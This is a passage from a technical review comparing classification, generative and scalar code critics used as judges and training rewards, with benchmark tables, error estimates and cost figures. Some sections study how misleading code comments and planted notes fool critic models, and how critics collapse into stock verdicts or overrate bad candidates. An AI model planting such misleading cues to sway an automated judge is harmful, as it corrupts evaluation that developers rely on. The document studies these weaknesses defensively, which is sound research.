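| Revisions | 55.5 / 57.9 | 74.7 / 72.2 | 86.5 / 97.6 | 72.2 / 75.9 | 62.1 / 64.1 |
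| Joint training | 54.8 / 59.2 | 73.9 / 76.7 | 87.9 / 97.6 | 72.2 / 77.8 | 63.4 / 63.4 |
| Merged | 56.8 / 57.0 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 92.3 / 96.6 | 74.8 / 77.4 | 67.6 / 64.1 |

(The three scores of Gemma's generative critic trained on commits average 75.7, slightly more than the printed 75.3.)

Nearly two-thirds of the classification critics' net lead on correctness comes from the critics trained on commits alone. Across the four base models, the generative versions of these critics scored between 48.0% and 51.8%, which is no better than guessing. The classification versions weren't much better, at 52.3% to 55.5%, but they scored higher with all four base models.

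Eight of the 16 comparisons involve critics that used both datasets, through joint training or merging. Generation won all eight on efficiency and on the three-objective average, and five on correctness. A developer with both datasets would normally want to use both, so these eight are closer to the choice developers face. However, this subset was chosen after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

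### Dependence on Gemma and on the weighting

The generative critics lead by an average of 1.7 points over all 16 comparisons. Their average lead is 4.7 points with Gemma-2-9B and 0.7 points across the other three base models.

Generation's lead with Gemma comes mostly from security, where Gemma's classification critics did worse than those of the other models. One possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Liu and colleagues used less than half the usual rate for Gemma to keep training stable. A classification critic has only one target token per example to learn from, so a low rate may have left it undertrained. If so, part of the gap comes from the training settings rather than the output form.

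The study's headline claim that CodeFavor improves accuracy by up to 28.8% also comes from Gemma. This is a relative gain for the merged generative critic, from 60.1% to 77.4%. Security contributed 14.6 of those 17.3 percentage points, and the untrained model had left about 95% of the security pairs undecided.

The three-objective average gives each objective the same weight, so one security pair counts about as much as three correctness pairs. If every pair counts equally, generation wins ten comparisons and classification six, and the average lead shrinks to 0.6 points. Two of classification's six wins are near ties. Its jointly trained Mistral Nemo critic got 855 of the 1,219 pairs right, compared with 854 for the generative critic, and its merged Mistral-7B critic got 838 right, compared with 836.

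### Sampling error

Some of these gaps could be due to the particular pairs in the benchmark. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of an accuracy p on n pairs:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 1.9 points for correctness (about 58% accuracy on 660 pairs) and 2.3 points for efficiency (about 75% on 352 pairs). For human preference, with only 145 pairs, it is about 4 points, so the average gap of 2.1 points there means little.

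Comparing two critics involves the errors of both. But they judge the same pairs, and tend to find the same ones hard, which cancels part of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the difference between two models A and B:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B).

Here r is the correlation between the two critics' scores on individual questions. Liu and colleagues published only totals, so r is unknown for their critics. If r is 0.5, a value Miller uses in an example, the difference has about the same error as a single score. A gap would then have to exceed roughly 3.8 points on correctness or 4.5 on efficiency to fall outside the usual 95% range.

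Seven of the 16 correctness gaps are that large, and six of those favour classification. Seven of the efficiency gaps are also that large, and six of those favour generation. So there is better evidence that classification is stronger on correctness and generation on efficiency than there is for the overall lead of 1.7 points.

The true standard errors are probably larger, because some pairs come from the same task. The 352 efficiency pairs cover only 121 tasks, and a critic that gets one pair wrong may get the task's other pairs wrong for the same reason. At the extreme, if each task's pairs were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 121 independent observations and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The problem is smaller for correctness, where no task has more than two pairs. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension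 test.

### One benchmark, one run

Sixteen independent coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 3 only about 2% of the time, but the 16 comparisons aren't independent. Every base model appears in four of them, the merged critics are averages of specialists that also appear in the comparison, and all 32 critics were trained on the same two datasets and evaluated on the same test.

Counting each base model once is safer. Generation led on efficiency by an average of 2.9 points for Mistral Nemo, 3.0 for Gemma, 3.6 for Llama and 7.1 for Mistral-7B. If either form were equally likely to lead for each model, the same form would lead for all four one time in eight, so this result is encouraging but hardly conclusive. On correctness, classification led on average for three of the models and generation led for Gemma.

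Training the same model twice on the same data can also give different scores, because of chance factors such as the order of the examples. Liu and colleagues don't report any repeated training runs. The ± figures in their results give the half points that a model received for undecided answers, and are not error bars. None of the trained critics has such a figure, so half points don't affect the comparison between the two forms.

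### The teacher's feedback

Only the generative critics learned from the teacher's written feedback, and this probably matters most for efficiency. Many efficiency pairs depend on facts that aren't visible in the code, such as the speed of Python's built-in functions, which run as optimised C code. The feedback can include such facts, whereas a classification critic has to infer them from many pairs labelled only with letters. The generative critics' lead on efficiency could therefore come from this training, from writing before they decide, or from both. CodeFavor's results can't separate these explanations because it includes neither the verdict-first critic suggested earlier nor one that learned to write from verdicts alone.

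Apart from a lower learning rate for Gemma, Liu and colleagues list one set of training settings for both forms. A learning rate that suits a loss over dozens of tokens may not suit a loss on a single token. The name of an example model in their released code suggests that training made only one pass over the data. Tuning the settings separately for each form might have improved either one.

### Stating the criterion

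The tests of criteria and comments mentioned earlier used two jointly trained classification critics, one based on Mistral Nemo and one on Mistral-7B, so they don't show whether generative critics would react the same way. In each cell below, Mistral Nemo's score comes first.

| Condition | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: specific criterion, no comments | 63.0 / 59.5 | 68.8 / 69.3 | 95.2 / 91.8 | 75.7 / 73.5 |
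| General criterion | 61.4 / 58.2 | 70.2 / 65.3 | 92.3 / 91.8 | 74.6 / 71.8 |
| Empty criterion | 64.8 / 55.0 | 64.5 / 60.8 | 82.6 / 73.9 | 70.6 / 63.2 |
| Comments in the test only | 59.1 / 53.3 | 69.3 / 67.6 | 95.7 / 90.3 | 74.8 / 70.4 |
| Comments in training and test | 52.1 / 60.5 | 64.5 / 67.6 | 94.7 / 79.2 | 70.4 / 69.1 |
| Comments in training only | 55.8 / 63.2 | 57.4 / 60.2 | 94.2 / 80.2 | 69.1 / 67.9 |

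Leaving the criterion empty lowered security scores most, by 12.6 and 17.9 points for the two critics. That makes sense because the instructions in those pairs are deliberately neutral, so the critic needs the criterion to know to look for vulnerabilities. Correctness depends less on the criterion, since an instruction already implies that the program should work, and Mistral Nemo's correctness score rose slightly without one. A general criterion recovered most of the loss for both critics, so writing one helps even when a user can't name the exact quality.

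### Comments in the code

When only the test programs had comments, correctness suffered but the other objectives changed little. Critics trained on commented code had lower averages than the normal critics, whether or not the test programs had comments.

When both training and test programs had comments, Mistral Nemo lost 10.9 points on correctness, while Mistral-7B gained 1.0. This condition required training new critics, unlike the test-only condition, so the disagreement may reflect either a real difference between the models or variation between training runs.

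In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that comments can mislead. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and removed all existing comments. They then asked large models to reason step by step about whether each program was correct.

Adding the comment "correct code" reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 65.3%. Comments that described the wrong task led GPT-4o to reject more correct Python programs, reducing its accuracy on them from 84.7% to 60.5%.

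The comments misled these models even though they wrote out their reasoning, so comments can probably mislead a generative critic too. Telling the models to write test cases first didn't solve the problem. Removing comments is an easy precaution, but it leaves other superficial cues, such as variable names. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with random letters, GPT-4o recognised only 55.4% of the incorrect Python programs.

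### Wrong verdicts with reasons

A false claim like the earlier one about the palindrome program also appears in a judgment of one of CodePrefBench's security pairs. The insecure program in the pair calls Python's `exec`, which runs any text it receives as code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that both programs used `exec` and preferred the insecure one. A simple text search would have shown that the other program doesn't contain the call.

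An argument can also be true but miss the main point. One efficiency task compares two programs that look for duplicates in a list. The faster one stops as soon as it finds a duplicate. DeepSeek V2.5's argument against this program was that it makes unnecessary copies of parts of the list. It does, but stopping early saves more time when a duplicate appears near the start. A text search wouldn't help here, and a developer would have to time the programs or understand how the two effects compare.

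Both examples come from large prompted models, and the CodeFavor critics in these case studies all use classification. Liu and colleagues measured how often their generative critics reached the right verdict, but not how often the feedback was true.

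## Does a small code critic gain from reasoning before it answers?

A small critic gains from reasoning, but how much depends on its size and how long it can reason. CodeFavor's generative critics wrote only a few sentences before their verdicts. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained critics with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters to write up to 16,384 tokens, and compared them with critics that wrote a short analysis. The longest reasoning raised average accuracy by 26 points at 14B and by 9 points at 1.5B.

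### The task and the test sets

As described earlier, the critics must pick the only fully correct program from a list of two to five, here for programming competition problems. A random choice is right 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. All the programs in a list come from the same language model, so a critic can't succeed by recognising the source of the better program, as it might on CodePrefBench.

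The researchers built the lists by having eight open models write programs in Python, C++ and Java, then running each program to see what share of the tests it passed. They trained the critics on 50,000 easy lists, in which a weaker model (7 to 9 billion parameters) wrote the programs and every wrong program passed at most half of the tests. The four test sets use problems that don't occur in training.

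| Test set | Lists | What differs from the training lists |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 3,000 | only the problems |
| Strong | 3,000 | larger models (27 to 70 billion parameters) wrote the programs |
| Hard | 3,000 | every wrong program passes 70% to 90% of the tests |
| Adversarial | 18,000 | the programs carry misleading notes |

The misleading notes come in six kinds. Some present a wrong program as the competition's reference solution or as the work of an experienced developer. Others claim that the correct program contains an error.

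The two measures are again selection accuracy and Kendall's τ. For τ, the critic compares every pair in a list, and each item's number of wins determines its rank.

### Reasoning style and token limit

The short-reasoning critics wrote a step-by-step analysis of up to 4,096 tokens. The long-reasoning critics started from models that already wrote long chains of thought, trying an idea, checking it and going back if it failed. The researchers trained three long-reasoning critics at each model size, with limits of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens (4k, 8k and 16k). Every critic received 781 training updates.

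The table gives averages over the four test sets, with τ multiplied by 100. The cost of a run is the published cost per update times 781, based on a price of $10.60 per hour for an H200, a data-centre chip.

| Size | Reasoning | Selection accuracy | Ranking (τ) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | short | 35.4 | 7.8 | $460 |
| 1.5B | long, 4k | 37.8 | 9.8 | $940 |
| 1.5B | long, 8k | 42.6 | 15.1 | $1,950 |
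| 1.5B | long, 16k | 44.4 | 19.1 | $6,100 |
| 7B | short | 50.1 | 25.9 | $1,620 |
| 7B | long, 4k | 51.3 | 26.6 | $2,780 |
| 7B | long, 8k | 56.8 | 28.4 | $5,610 |
| 7B | long, 16k | 65.1 | 41.1 | $11,800 |
| 14B | short | 54.3 | 29.3 | $7,390 |
| 14B | long, 4k | 62.7 | 34.7 | $6,680 |
| 14B | long, 8k | 68.9 | 39.7 | $11,600 |
| 14B | long, 16k | 80.5 | 52.0 | $28,900 |

The short-reasoning critic and the 4k critic have the same token limit, so the gap between them reflects reasoning style. The gap is 2.4 points at 1.5B, 1.2 at 7B and 8.4 at 14B. Raising the limit from 4k to 16k adds another 6.6, 13.7 and 17.8 points. At every size, at least two-thirds of the total gain comes from the higher limit, so a model that has learned to write long chains of thought benefits little from them if it has to stop early.

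The 1.5B critic gained only 1.8 points in selection when its limit rose from 8k to 16k, though its ranking kept improving. This last doubling gave the larger critics their biggest gains, 8.3 points at 7B and 11.6 at 14B. Their accuracy had not levelled off by 16k, so a higher limit might have helped them further.

### Near-misses and misleading notes

Results differ greatly between the test sets, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the selection accuracy of the short-reasoning, 4k and 16k critics, in that order.

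| Test set | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 38.8 / 42.7 / 49.6 | 57.7 / 59.5 / 74.8 | 63.5 / 73.2 / 88.0 |
| Strong | 40.5 / 40.7 / 46.1 | 51.8 / 55.0 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 65.0 / 83.7 |
| Hard | 31.2 / 36.3 / 40.7 | 38.6 / 46.7 / 53.1 | 44.2 / 54.6 / 66.8 |
| Adversarial | 31.0 / 31.2 / 41.0 | 52.2 / 44.0 / 65.0 | 54.2 / 58.1 / 83.7 |

At 7B, switching to the long reasoning style at the same limit raised accuracy by about 8 points on the hard lists and lowered it by about as much on the adversarial lists. These effects cancel out, so reasoning style seems to make almost no difference overall.

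Reasoning helps on hard lists because a program that passes 80% of its tests probably fails only on unusual inputs, and the critic has to trace the code to find them. The loss on adversarial lists is harder to explain. A 4k-token limit may leave the critic enough room to adopt a planted claim but not enough to check it. With 16k tokens, the 7B critic scored 13 points higher on these lists than the short-reasoning critic. Long reasoning therefore seems to help, but reasoning does not in itself protect a critic, since Moon and colleagues found that large models are misled by false comments even when they reason step by step.

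After the last doubling, from 8k to 16k, the 7B critic judged near-misses on the hard lists better but more often failed to give a readable verdict. Accuracy among readable replies rose from about 54% to 59%, while the share of replies without a readable verdict rose from 1.4% to 9.4%. Because those replies count as wrong, overall accuracy barely changed, from 53.2% to 53.1%.

### The cost of reasoning

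The critics all got the same number of updates but not the same compute. The 16k run used 13 times as much compute as the short-reasoning run at 1.5B, 7 times as much at 7B and 4 times as much at 14B. The short-reasoning critics might have caught up somewhat if the researchers had trained them for more updates, using as much compute as the 16k run.

For a given amount of training compute, a larger model with a lower token limit usually did better than a smaller one with a higher limit. The 14B critic with an 8k limit took about as much compute to train as the 7B critic with a 16k limit, and scored 68.9% against 65.1%. The 7B critic with a 4k limit took less than half as much compute as the 1.5B critic with a 16k limit, and scored 51.3% against 44.4%. The short-reasoning 14B critic was an exception, since it took more compute than the 7B critic with an 8k limit but was less accurate.

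These figures cover only training, but long reasoning also means that every later verdict takes more compute. Ranking five programs requires ten pairwise judgements. If each used the full 16k limit, the critic would generate about 164,000 tokens, compared with ten for a classifier that outputs one token per judgement.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) gives a general formula for selection. If a model writes N solutions and a generative critic judges each one M times, the user pays for

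N(1 + M)

long texts. With eight solutions and four judgements of each, that is 40 texts. A classification critic needs only the eight solutions and one quick pass over each. If the texts are of similar length, the user could spend the savings on roughly 32 more solutions. A reasoning critic therefore has to be accurate enough to beat a cheap critic choosing from a much larger pool.

In the experiments by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, taking the majority verdict of several judgements did not help the short-reasoning critics and modestly helped the long-reasoning ones, most of all at 16k tokens. Voting never made up for training with a lower token limit.

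### Learning to finish

All the critics so far learned on-policy, so each update used judgements the critic had just written. Writing so many judgements takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained long-reasoning critics with methods that use less.

As an alternative, the researchers trained the critic offline on a stored collection of right and wrong judgements, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a right judgement more likely relative to a wrong one for the same list. A compromise is to have the critic write judgements for 256 lists at once and update it four times before it writes more. The researchers also tried both on-policy and offline training on right judgements only. Each table cell gives the selection accuracy, followed by the share of replies with a readable verdict where they reported it.

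| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, right and wrong judgements | 44.4 (99%) | 65.1 (93%) | 80.5 (96%) |
| In large batches, right and wrong | 39.0 (99%) | 55.5 (95%) | 75.3 (99%) |
| Offline, right and wrong | 21.1 (43%) | 55.9 (94%) | 73.9 (99%) |
| On-policy, right only | 32.3 (73%) | 52.7 (85%) | 67.2 (97%) |
| Offline, right only | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |

At 1.5B, removing either on-policy training or wrong judgements left the critic far below chance, but this seems to be mainly because fewer of its replies were readable. Dividing each critic's accuracy by its share of readable replies gives about 49% correct among those replies for the offline critic trained on right and wrong judgements, 44% for the critic trained on-policy on right judgements only, and 45% for the full recipe.

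The critics may have finished mostly on the easier lists, which would make those with many unfinished replies look better than they are. Still, much of what the smallest critic learned from the full recipe seems to be how to reach a verdict at all. This is probably because on-policy training penalises the critic for its own unfinished replies, which a collection stored in advance can't contain. The voting results also suggest this. With eight samples per list, the offline 1.5B critic nearly matched the critic trained in large batches, largely because at least one of eight samples was more likely to finish than a single sample.

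Readability doesn't explain the gain at 14B, where nearly all replies were readable. At that size, the full recipe still scored 6.7 points more than offline training and 13.3 points more than training only on correct judgements, so it improved the judgements themselves.

Another weakness of training on right judgements alone is that easy lists supply most of them. When the researchers used every right judgement, the 14B critic reached only 51.2%. Limiting each list to five right judgements raised this to 67.2%, the figure in the table. Even so, the larger critics' training reward stopped rising or fell during the run, while it kept rising with the full recipe.

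Offline training is good value at 14B. It cost about $5,500, including the stored judgements, against $28,900 for the full recipe. It was cheaper than every on-policy 14B run, and its critic was more accurate than all of theirs except the one with a 16k limit. On the hard lists it scored 67.6%, slightly above the 16k critic's 66.8%. The full recipe was worth the extra money mainly for programs by stronger models, where it led by 9 points, and for misleading notes, where it led by 13. At 1.5B, offline training saved less than a quarter of the cost and produced an unusable critic.

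### Choosing among sixteen programs

The researchers also tested the critics in best-of-N selection. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 competition problems, and each critic chose one program per problem. Random selection solved 15.6% of the problems. A perfect critic would have solved 26.2%, because none of the 16 programs was correct for the other problems.

| Size | Short reasoning | Long, 4k | Long, 8k | Long, 16k |
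|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16.6 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 7B | 18.8 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 18.6 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The 14B critic with a 16k reasoning limit achieved 87% of the possible improvement over random selection, while the 14B critic with short reasoning achieved 28%. Without long reasoning, the 14B critic was no better than the 7B one. Each figure has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between the two 14B critics is far larger than that margin.

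Competition problems may favour reasoning because they have exact specifications and many edge cases. The researchers also tested the critics on the benchmark that Paul and colleagues built for *Themis*, which covers other kinds of code and several criteria. Moving from short to 16k reasoning raised accuracy on its pairs from 56.5% to 57.9% at 1.5B, from 66.8% to 70.3% at 7B and from 72.3% to 85.3% at 14B. The 1.5B critic therefore gained only 1.4 percentage points from 13 times as much training compute.

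### No critic without reasoning

These experiments compare two amounts of reasoning, so they can't show how well a critic would do without any. Even the short-reasoning critic is prompted to give "step-by-step reasoning" before its answer, and none of the experiments, including the supplementary ones, uses a scalar reward model or a one-token classifier.

The two styles also start from different models: the short-reasoning critics began as Qwen2.5-Instruct models, without the DeepSeek-R1 training that the long-reasoning ones had. Part of the gap between the styles may come from what that earlier training taught about code. The gap between token limits is safer evidence because those critics share a starting point.

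The researchers trained each critic only once, and nearly all the critics belong to one model family. Olmo3-7B, from a different family, gave a similar result, scoring 57.3% with short reasoning and 76.1% with long. That comparison has the same weakness, since Olmo3 also comes as separate instruction and reasoning models.

Some recent models can reason or answer directly with the same weights, which removes this problem. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, prompted three small Qwen3 models to compare pairs of answers with reasoning switched on and off. In the category of a general benchmark that covers mathematics and code, reasoning made a large difference:

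| Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.5 | 70.3 | 4.3 times |
| 1.7B | 65.8 | 86.9 | 2.9 times |
| 4B | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.5 times |

Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to the order of the answers. In the same category, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same after the answers swapped places rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. Showing the model seven worked examples instead of letting it reason took more than three times as much computation and raised its accuracy by only about 2 points.

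Two differences in setup may explain why Jayarao and colleagues found gains of around 20 points at these sizes, while reasoning style made a difference of 2.4 points in the 1.5B code critic. They didn't train their models to judge, and they allowed outputs much longer than 4k. Training on verdicts may give a critic that doesn't reason at length some of the skill that an untrained model gets from written reasoning. Their results are good evidence for switching reasoning on in a model not trained to judge, but weaker evidence about which kind of critic to train.

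The same doubt applies to the benchmark results of Jiang and colleagues, which compare different models. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, picked the correct program in 71.2% of pairs. Three trained judges of 14 to 70 billion parameters that reason only briefly or not at all scored between 57% and 60%. However, Qwen3-8B scored only 54.1% at telling a correct test case from an incorrect one, while Qwen3-14B scored 67.5%. To judge a test case, a model has to work out the right output from the problem statement alone, and the 8B model mostly couldn't, even with long reasoning.

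One experiment did remove reasoning during training. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one 1.7B model to solve mathematics problems and check the solutions. When they switched off extended reasoning, the model's written checks shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 training steps. It ended up giving only stock verdicts such as "The answer is correct", which were much less accurate than those of the version that reasoned.

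This shows that reinforcement learning on verdicts won't necessarily preserve a written argument. If bare guesses get enough reward, the critic may stop writing explanations. But the experiment isn't a fair test of classification critics, because the training labels came from majority votes among the model's own answers and the reward depended only on whether its sampled verdict agreed with them. A CodeFavor classifier learns from a more direct signal, the probability it gives the correct letter on every pair.

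In the closest test on code, a critic gained little from writing a rubric as well as a score. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B critic to score a coding agent's next action, such as a command or an edit. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the critic chose among them. The researchers trained three versions from the same starting model: one without a rubric, one that wrote a rubric and a score together, and one that wrote the rubric in a separate step first.

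One agent resolved 76.9%, 76.9% and 77.2% of 500 software issues with the three versions of the critic, and 75.5% without a critic. Another agent resolved 73.2%, 73.9% and 74.3% with them, and 72.6% without. The differences between the versions are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The critic also intervened in fewer than 4% of the agents' steps, so it had little opportunity to affect the outcome. The first agent resolved 76.9% even when its critic was the same model before Zou and colleagues trained it. The number of resolved issues is therefore not sensitive enough to show whether the written rubric improved the critic's judgement.

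## Which form works better on unfamiliar code and as a training reward?

The studies seem to disagree, mostly because each compares a different pair of designs. On unfamiliar chat and reasoning data, critics that compare two answers in one prompt did better than scalar reward models trained on the same pairs. On a large collection of code pairs, scalar models did far better than generative critics, but those critics had to score one program at a time. One scalar model worked slightly better as the reward in code training than real tests did.

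### Familiar and unfamiliar data

For *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained two kinds of critic from the same Llama models on the same 400,000 preference pairs: a scalar reward model and the A/B classifier that they call generative.

The critics were tested on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, and on two benchmarks from other sources. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

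| Critic | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning (includes code) | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 76.0 |
| 8B A/B classifier | 66.8 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| 3B scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 61.1 | 76.1 |
| 3B A/B classifier | 65.3 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 77.2 |

The scalar models lead by 2.5 to 3.0 points on familiar pairs. This lead is borderline, because a gap on 1,000 pairs has to exceed about 2.9 points to fall outside the usual 95% range, assuming the same correlation of 0.5 as for CodePrefBench. The A/B classifiers' 6-point lead on RewardBench is well above the threshold there, which the same calculation puts at about 1.5 points.

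Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that a scalar model overfits more easily because its task is simpler. The A/B classifier handles two answers and an extra prompt in one sequence, which makes its training examples noisier and more varied. They didn't test this explanation separately. The A/B classifier also used more computation for each verdict, because it averaged its score over both orders of the answers.

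Adding a term like the λ term in the *Themis* loss, which continues to train a scalar model to write answers, may reduce the overfitting. Such a term raised the 8B scalar model's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered the 3B model's from 72.8% to 71.2%, so it doesn't help reliably.

Before the preference training, the full GRAM recipe adds a stage in which the model learns to write two answers to each prompt without being told which is better. This raised the 8B A/B classifier to 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on familiar pairs, beating the plain scalar model on both. An A/B classifier can therefore do well on unfamiliar data without losing accuracy on familiar data.

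With the extra stage, the critic also needed less labelled data to adapt to a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM judged summaries with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a critic trained on all 92,000 available pairs.

Overfitting matters more when a critic chooses among many candidates, because there is a greater chance that the critic will overrate a bad one. In best-of-N selection with up to 244 answers, the scalar critics' choices scored well with a reward model trained on data from the critics' own source, but poorly with one trained on data closer to the test prompts. For the baseline critics, the second model's scores began to fall at about 54 answers.

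### Code in eight languages

None of this shows how the two forms compare on unfamiliar code. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The pairs cover five criteria (correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security), and more than half concern correctness.

Some pairs come from existing datasets, including 173 of CodePrefBench's security pairs. The rest come from GitHub commits that changed a single file. Several language models had to agree that each commit served one clear purpose, such as fixing a vulnerability. People wrote most of the programs, so a critic can't do well just by favouring the style of a large model.

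| Critic | Form | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B | scalar | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | scalar | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | scalar | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| R3-8B | generative | 52.9 | 39.9 | 29.1 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 43.2 |
| R3-14B | generative | 56.8 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 45.4 |
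| Nemotron-GenRM-32B | generative | 79.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| LMUnit-72B | generative | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |

The 46.6-point gap between Themis-RM-8B and R3-8B is weak evidence about which form works better, because their training data were not matched. Paul and colleagues trained their own Themis-RM models on more than 350,000 code pairs. They collected many of these with the same commit pipeline as the benchmark, though from different projects and earlier years. The benchmark therefore resembles Themis-RM's training data much more than it resembles the other models' training data.

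Skywork-V2-8B is a fairer comparison because it is a general-purpose scalar model and, like R3-8B, starts from Qwen3-8B. It still leads R3-8B by 36.7 points, although the two models also differ in their training data.

### Coarse scores and ties

Paul and colleagues attribute the generative critics' poor results partly to the "low resolution of text-based scoring". These critics read one program, reason about it and write a score. A generative critic might write 4 out of 5 for two similar programs that a scalar model would score 2.13 and 2.09.

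Ties are common even between unrelated programs. If a critic gives 20% of programs a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5, two programs picked at random get the same score 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²). Two versions of the same file should tie even more often.

The benchmark measures preference accuracy, and the results suggest that it counts ties as errors. A critic that guesses gets about 50%. To get 6.9% on the memory pairs without ties, LMUnit would have to recognise the better program almost every time and then choose the other one. R3-8B's results also fit this explanation. It did worst on readability, memory and security, where roughly 80% to 90% of the pairs are two versions of a file from a commit, compared with less than 20% for correctness and speed. Replies without a readable score may also have lowered the results, if they counted as errors.

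Giving half credit for ties would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. R3-8B got no credit on 56.8% of the pairs. Even if all of these were ties, half credit would raise its score by 28.4 points to 71.6%, still well below Skywork's 80.0%.

Generative critics do much better on this benchmark when given both programs together. The 14B critic that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained to reason at length scored 85.3%, compared with 45.4% for R3-14B. These two also had different training data, but the gap is so large that the judging format probably accounts for much of it. The scalar Themis-RM-14B scored higher still, at 91.2%.

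### Unfamiliar programming languages

In a more controlled experiment, Paul and colleagues trained 8B scalar models on 50,000 pairs each, varying only the programming languages. The model trained on Python alone got 86.0% on Python and did nearly as well on JavaScript and Ruby, which, like Python, check types only while a program runs. It scored between 69.5% and 73.5% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java, 12 to 15 points below a model trained on the same number of pairs from all eight languages.

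The all-language model lost less than a point on Python (85.2%), so training a scalar critic on more languages left fewer of them unfamiliar with little loss in performance. The experiment had no A/B or generative version, so it doesn't show whether either would have handled a new language better.

Accuracy on pairs also poorly predicted how well critics ranked longer lists. The researchers had critics score 40 programs per competition problem and compared the rankings with test results. Athene-RM-70B, a general scalar model, was slightly more accurate than CodeScaler-8B on the benchmark's pairs (81.2% against 79.1%). But its median rank correlation on C++ programs was −0.06, no better than a random ordering, while CodeScaler's was 0.44.

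### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO need a numerical reward for every program. A scalar model outputs one directly, but a pairwise critic only predicts which of two programs is better. The usual solution is to compare each new program with one reference program. The reward is then the critic's probability that the new program is better.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained scalar and generative critics on the same 40,500 labelled pairs of chat answers, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The generative critics, which reasoned before choosing, were clearly better at picking the preferred answer on two benchmarks. The study then used each critic to train an 8B chat model.

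The results below are from AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 prompts. Each figure is the percentage of cases where a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's, corrected for answer length. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 27.4%.

| Reward | 3B critic | 8B critic |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative critic's probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| The same without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
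| Generative critic's win count | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Win count with eight votes per comparison | 37.8 | 40.0 |

At 3B, the generative critic's advantage shrank to 0.9 points when its probability served as the reward, a difference within the sampling error for 805 prompts. Removing the reasoning, so that the critic output only its choice, made little difference at either size.

One reason is that written reasoning tends to push the final probability close to 0 or 1. In a related test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a generative critic to rate one answer at a time and measured the probability it gave to a positive rating. This was below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for 11.7%. Scores therefore remain coarse even when they are read from the probability instead of the written score.

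For example, suppose a model writes four programs, and the best three all clearly beat the reference. Their probabilities of winning are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, and the worst program's is 0.01. If these probabilities are the rewards, the GRPO advantages are 0.59, 0.59, 0.56 and −1.73, so training encourages the third-best program almost as strongly as the best.

The win counts in the table avoid this by comparing the answers with each other. The reward for an answer o is

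r(o) = α × (number of other answers in the group that o beats),

where α is a constant. In the example, the four programs win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The critic now encourages the best program most and discourages the third-best.

Counting wins gives a reliable order but loses information about the margins between answers. If the verdicts are consistent, the counts for four answers are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the best is slightly or vastly better than the second. Wang, Zhu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that win counts also reflect how much better one answer is than another.

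It also takes more computation. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 judgements for each prompt. With 8B critics, training took 13.2 hours, compared with 8.2 hours for the scalar model. A faster version compares each answer with a fixed set of eight answers prepared in advance, instead of with the other new answers. It took 10.6 hours and scored 39.4%.

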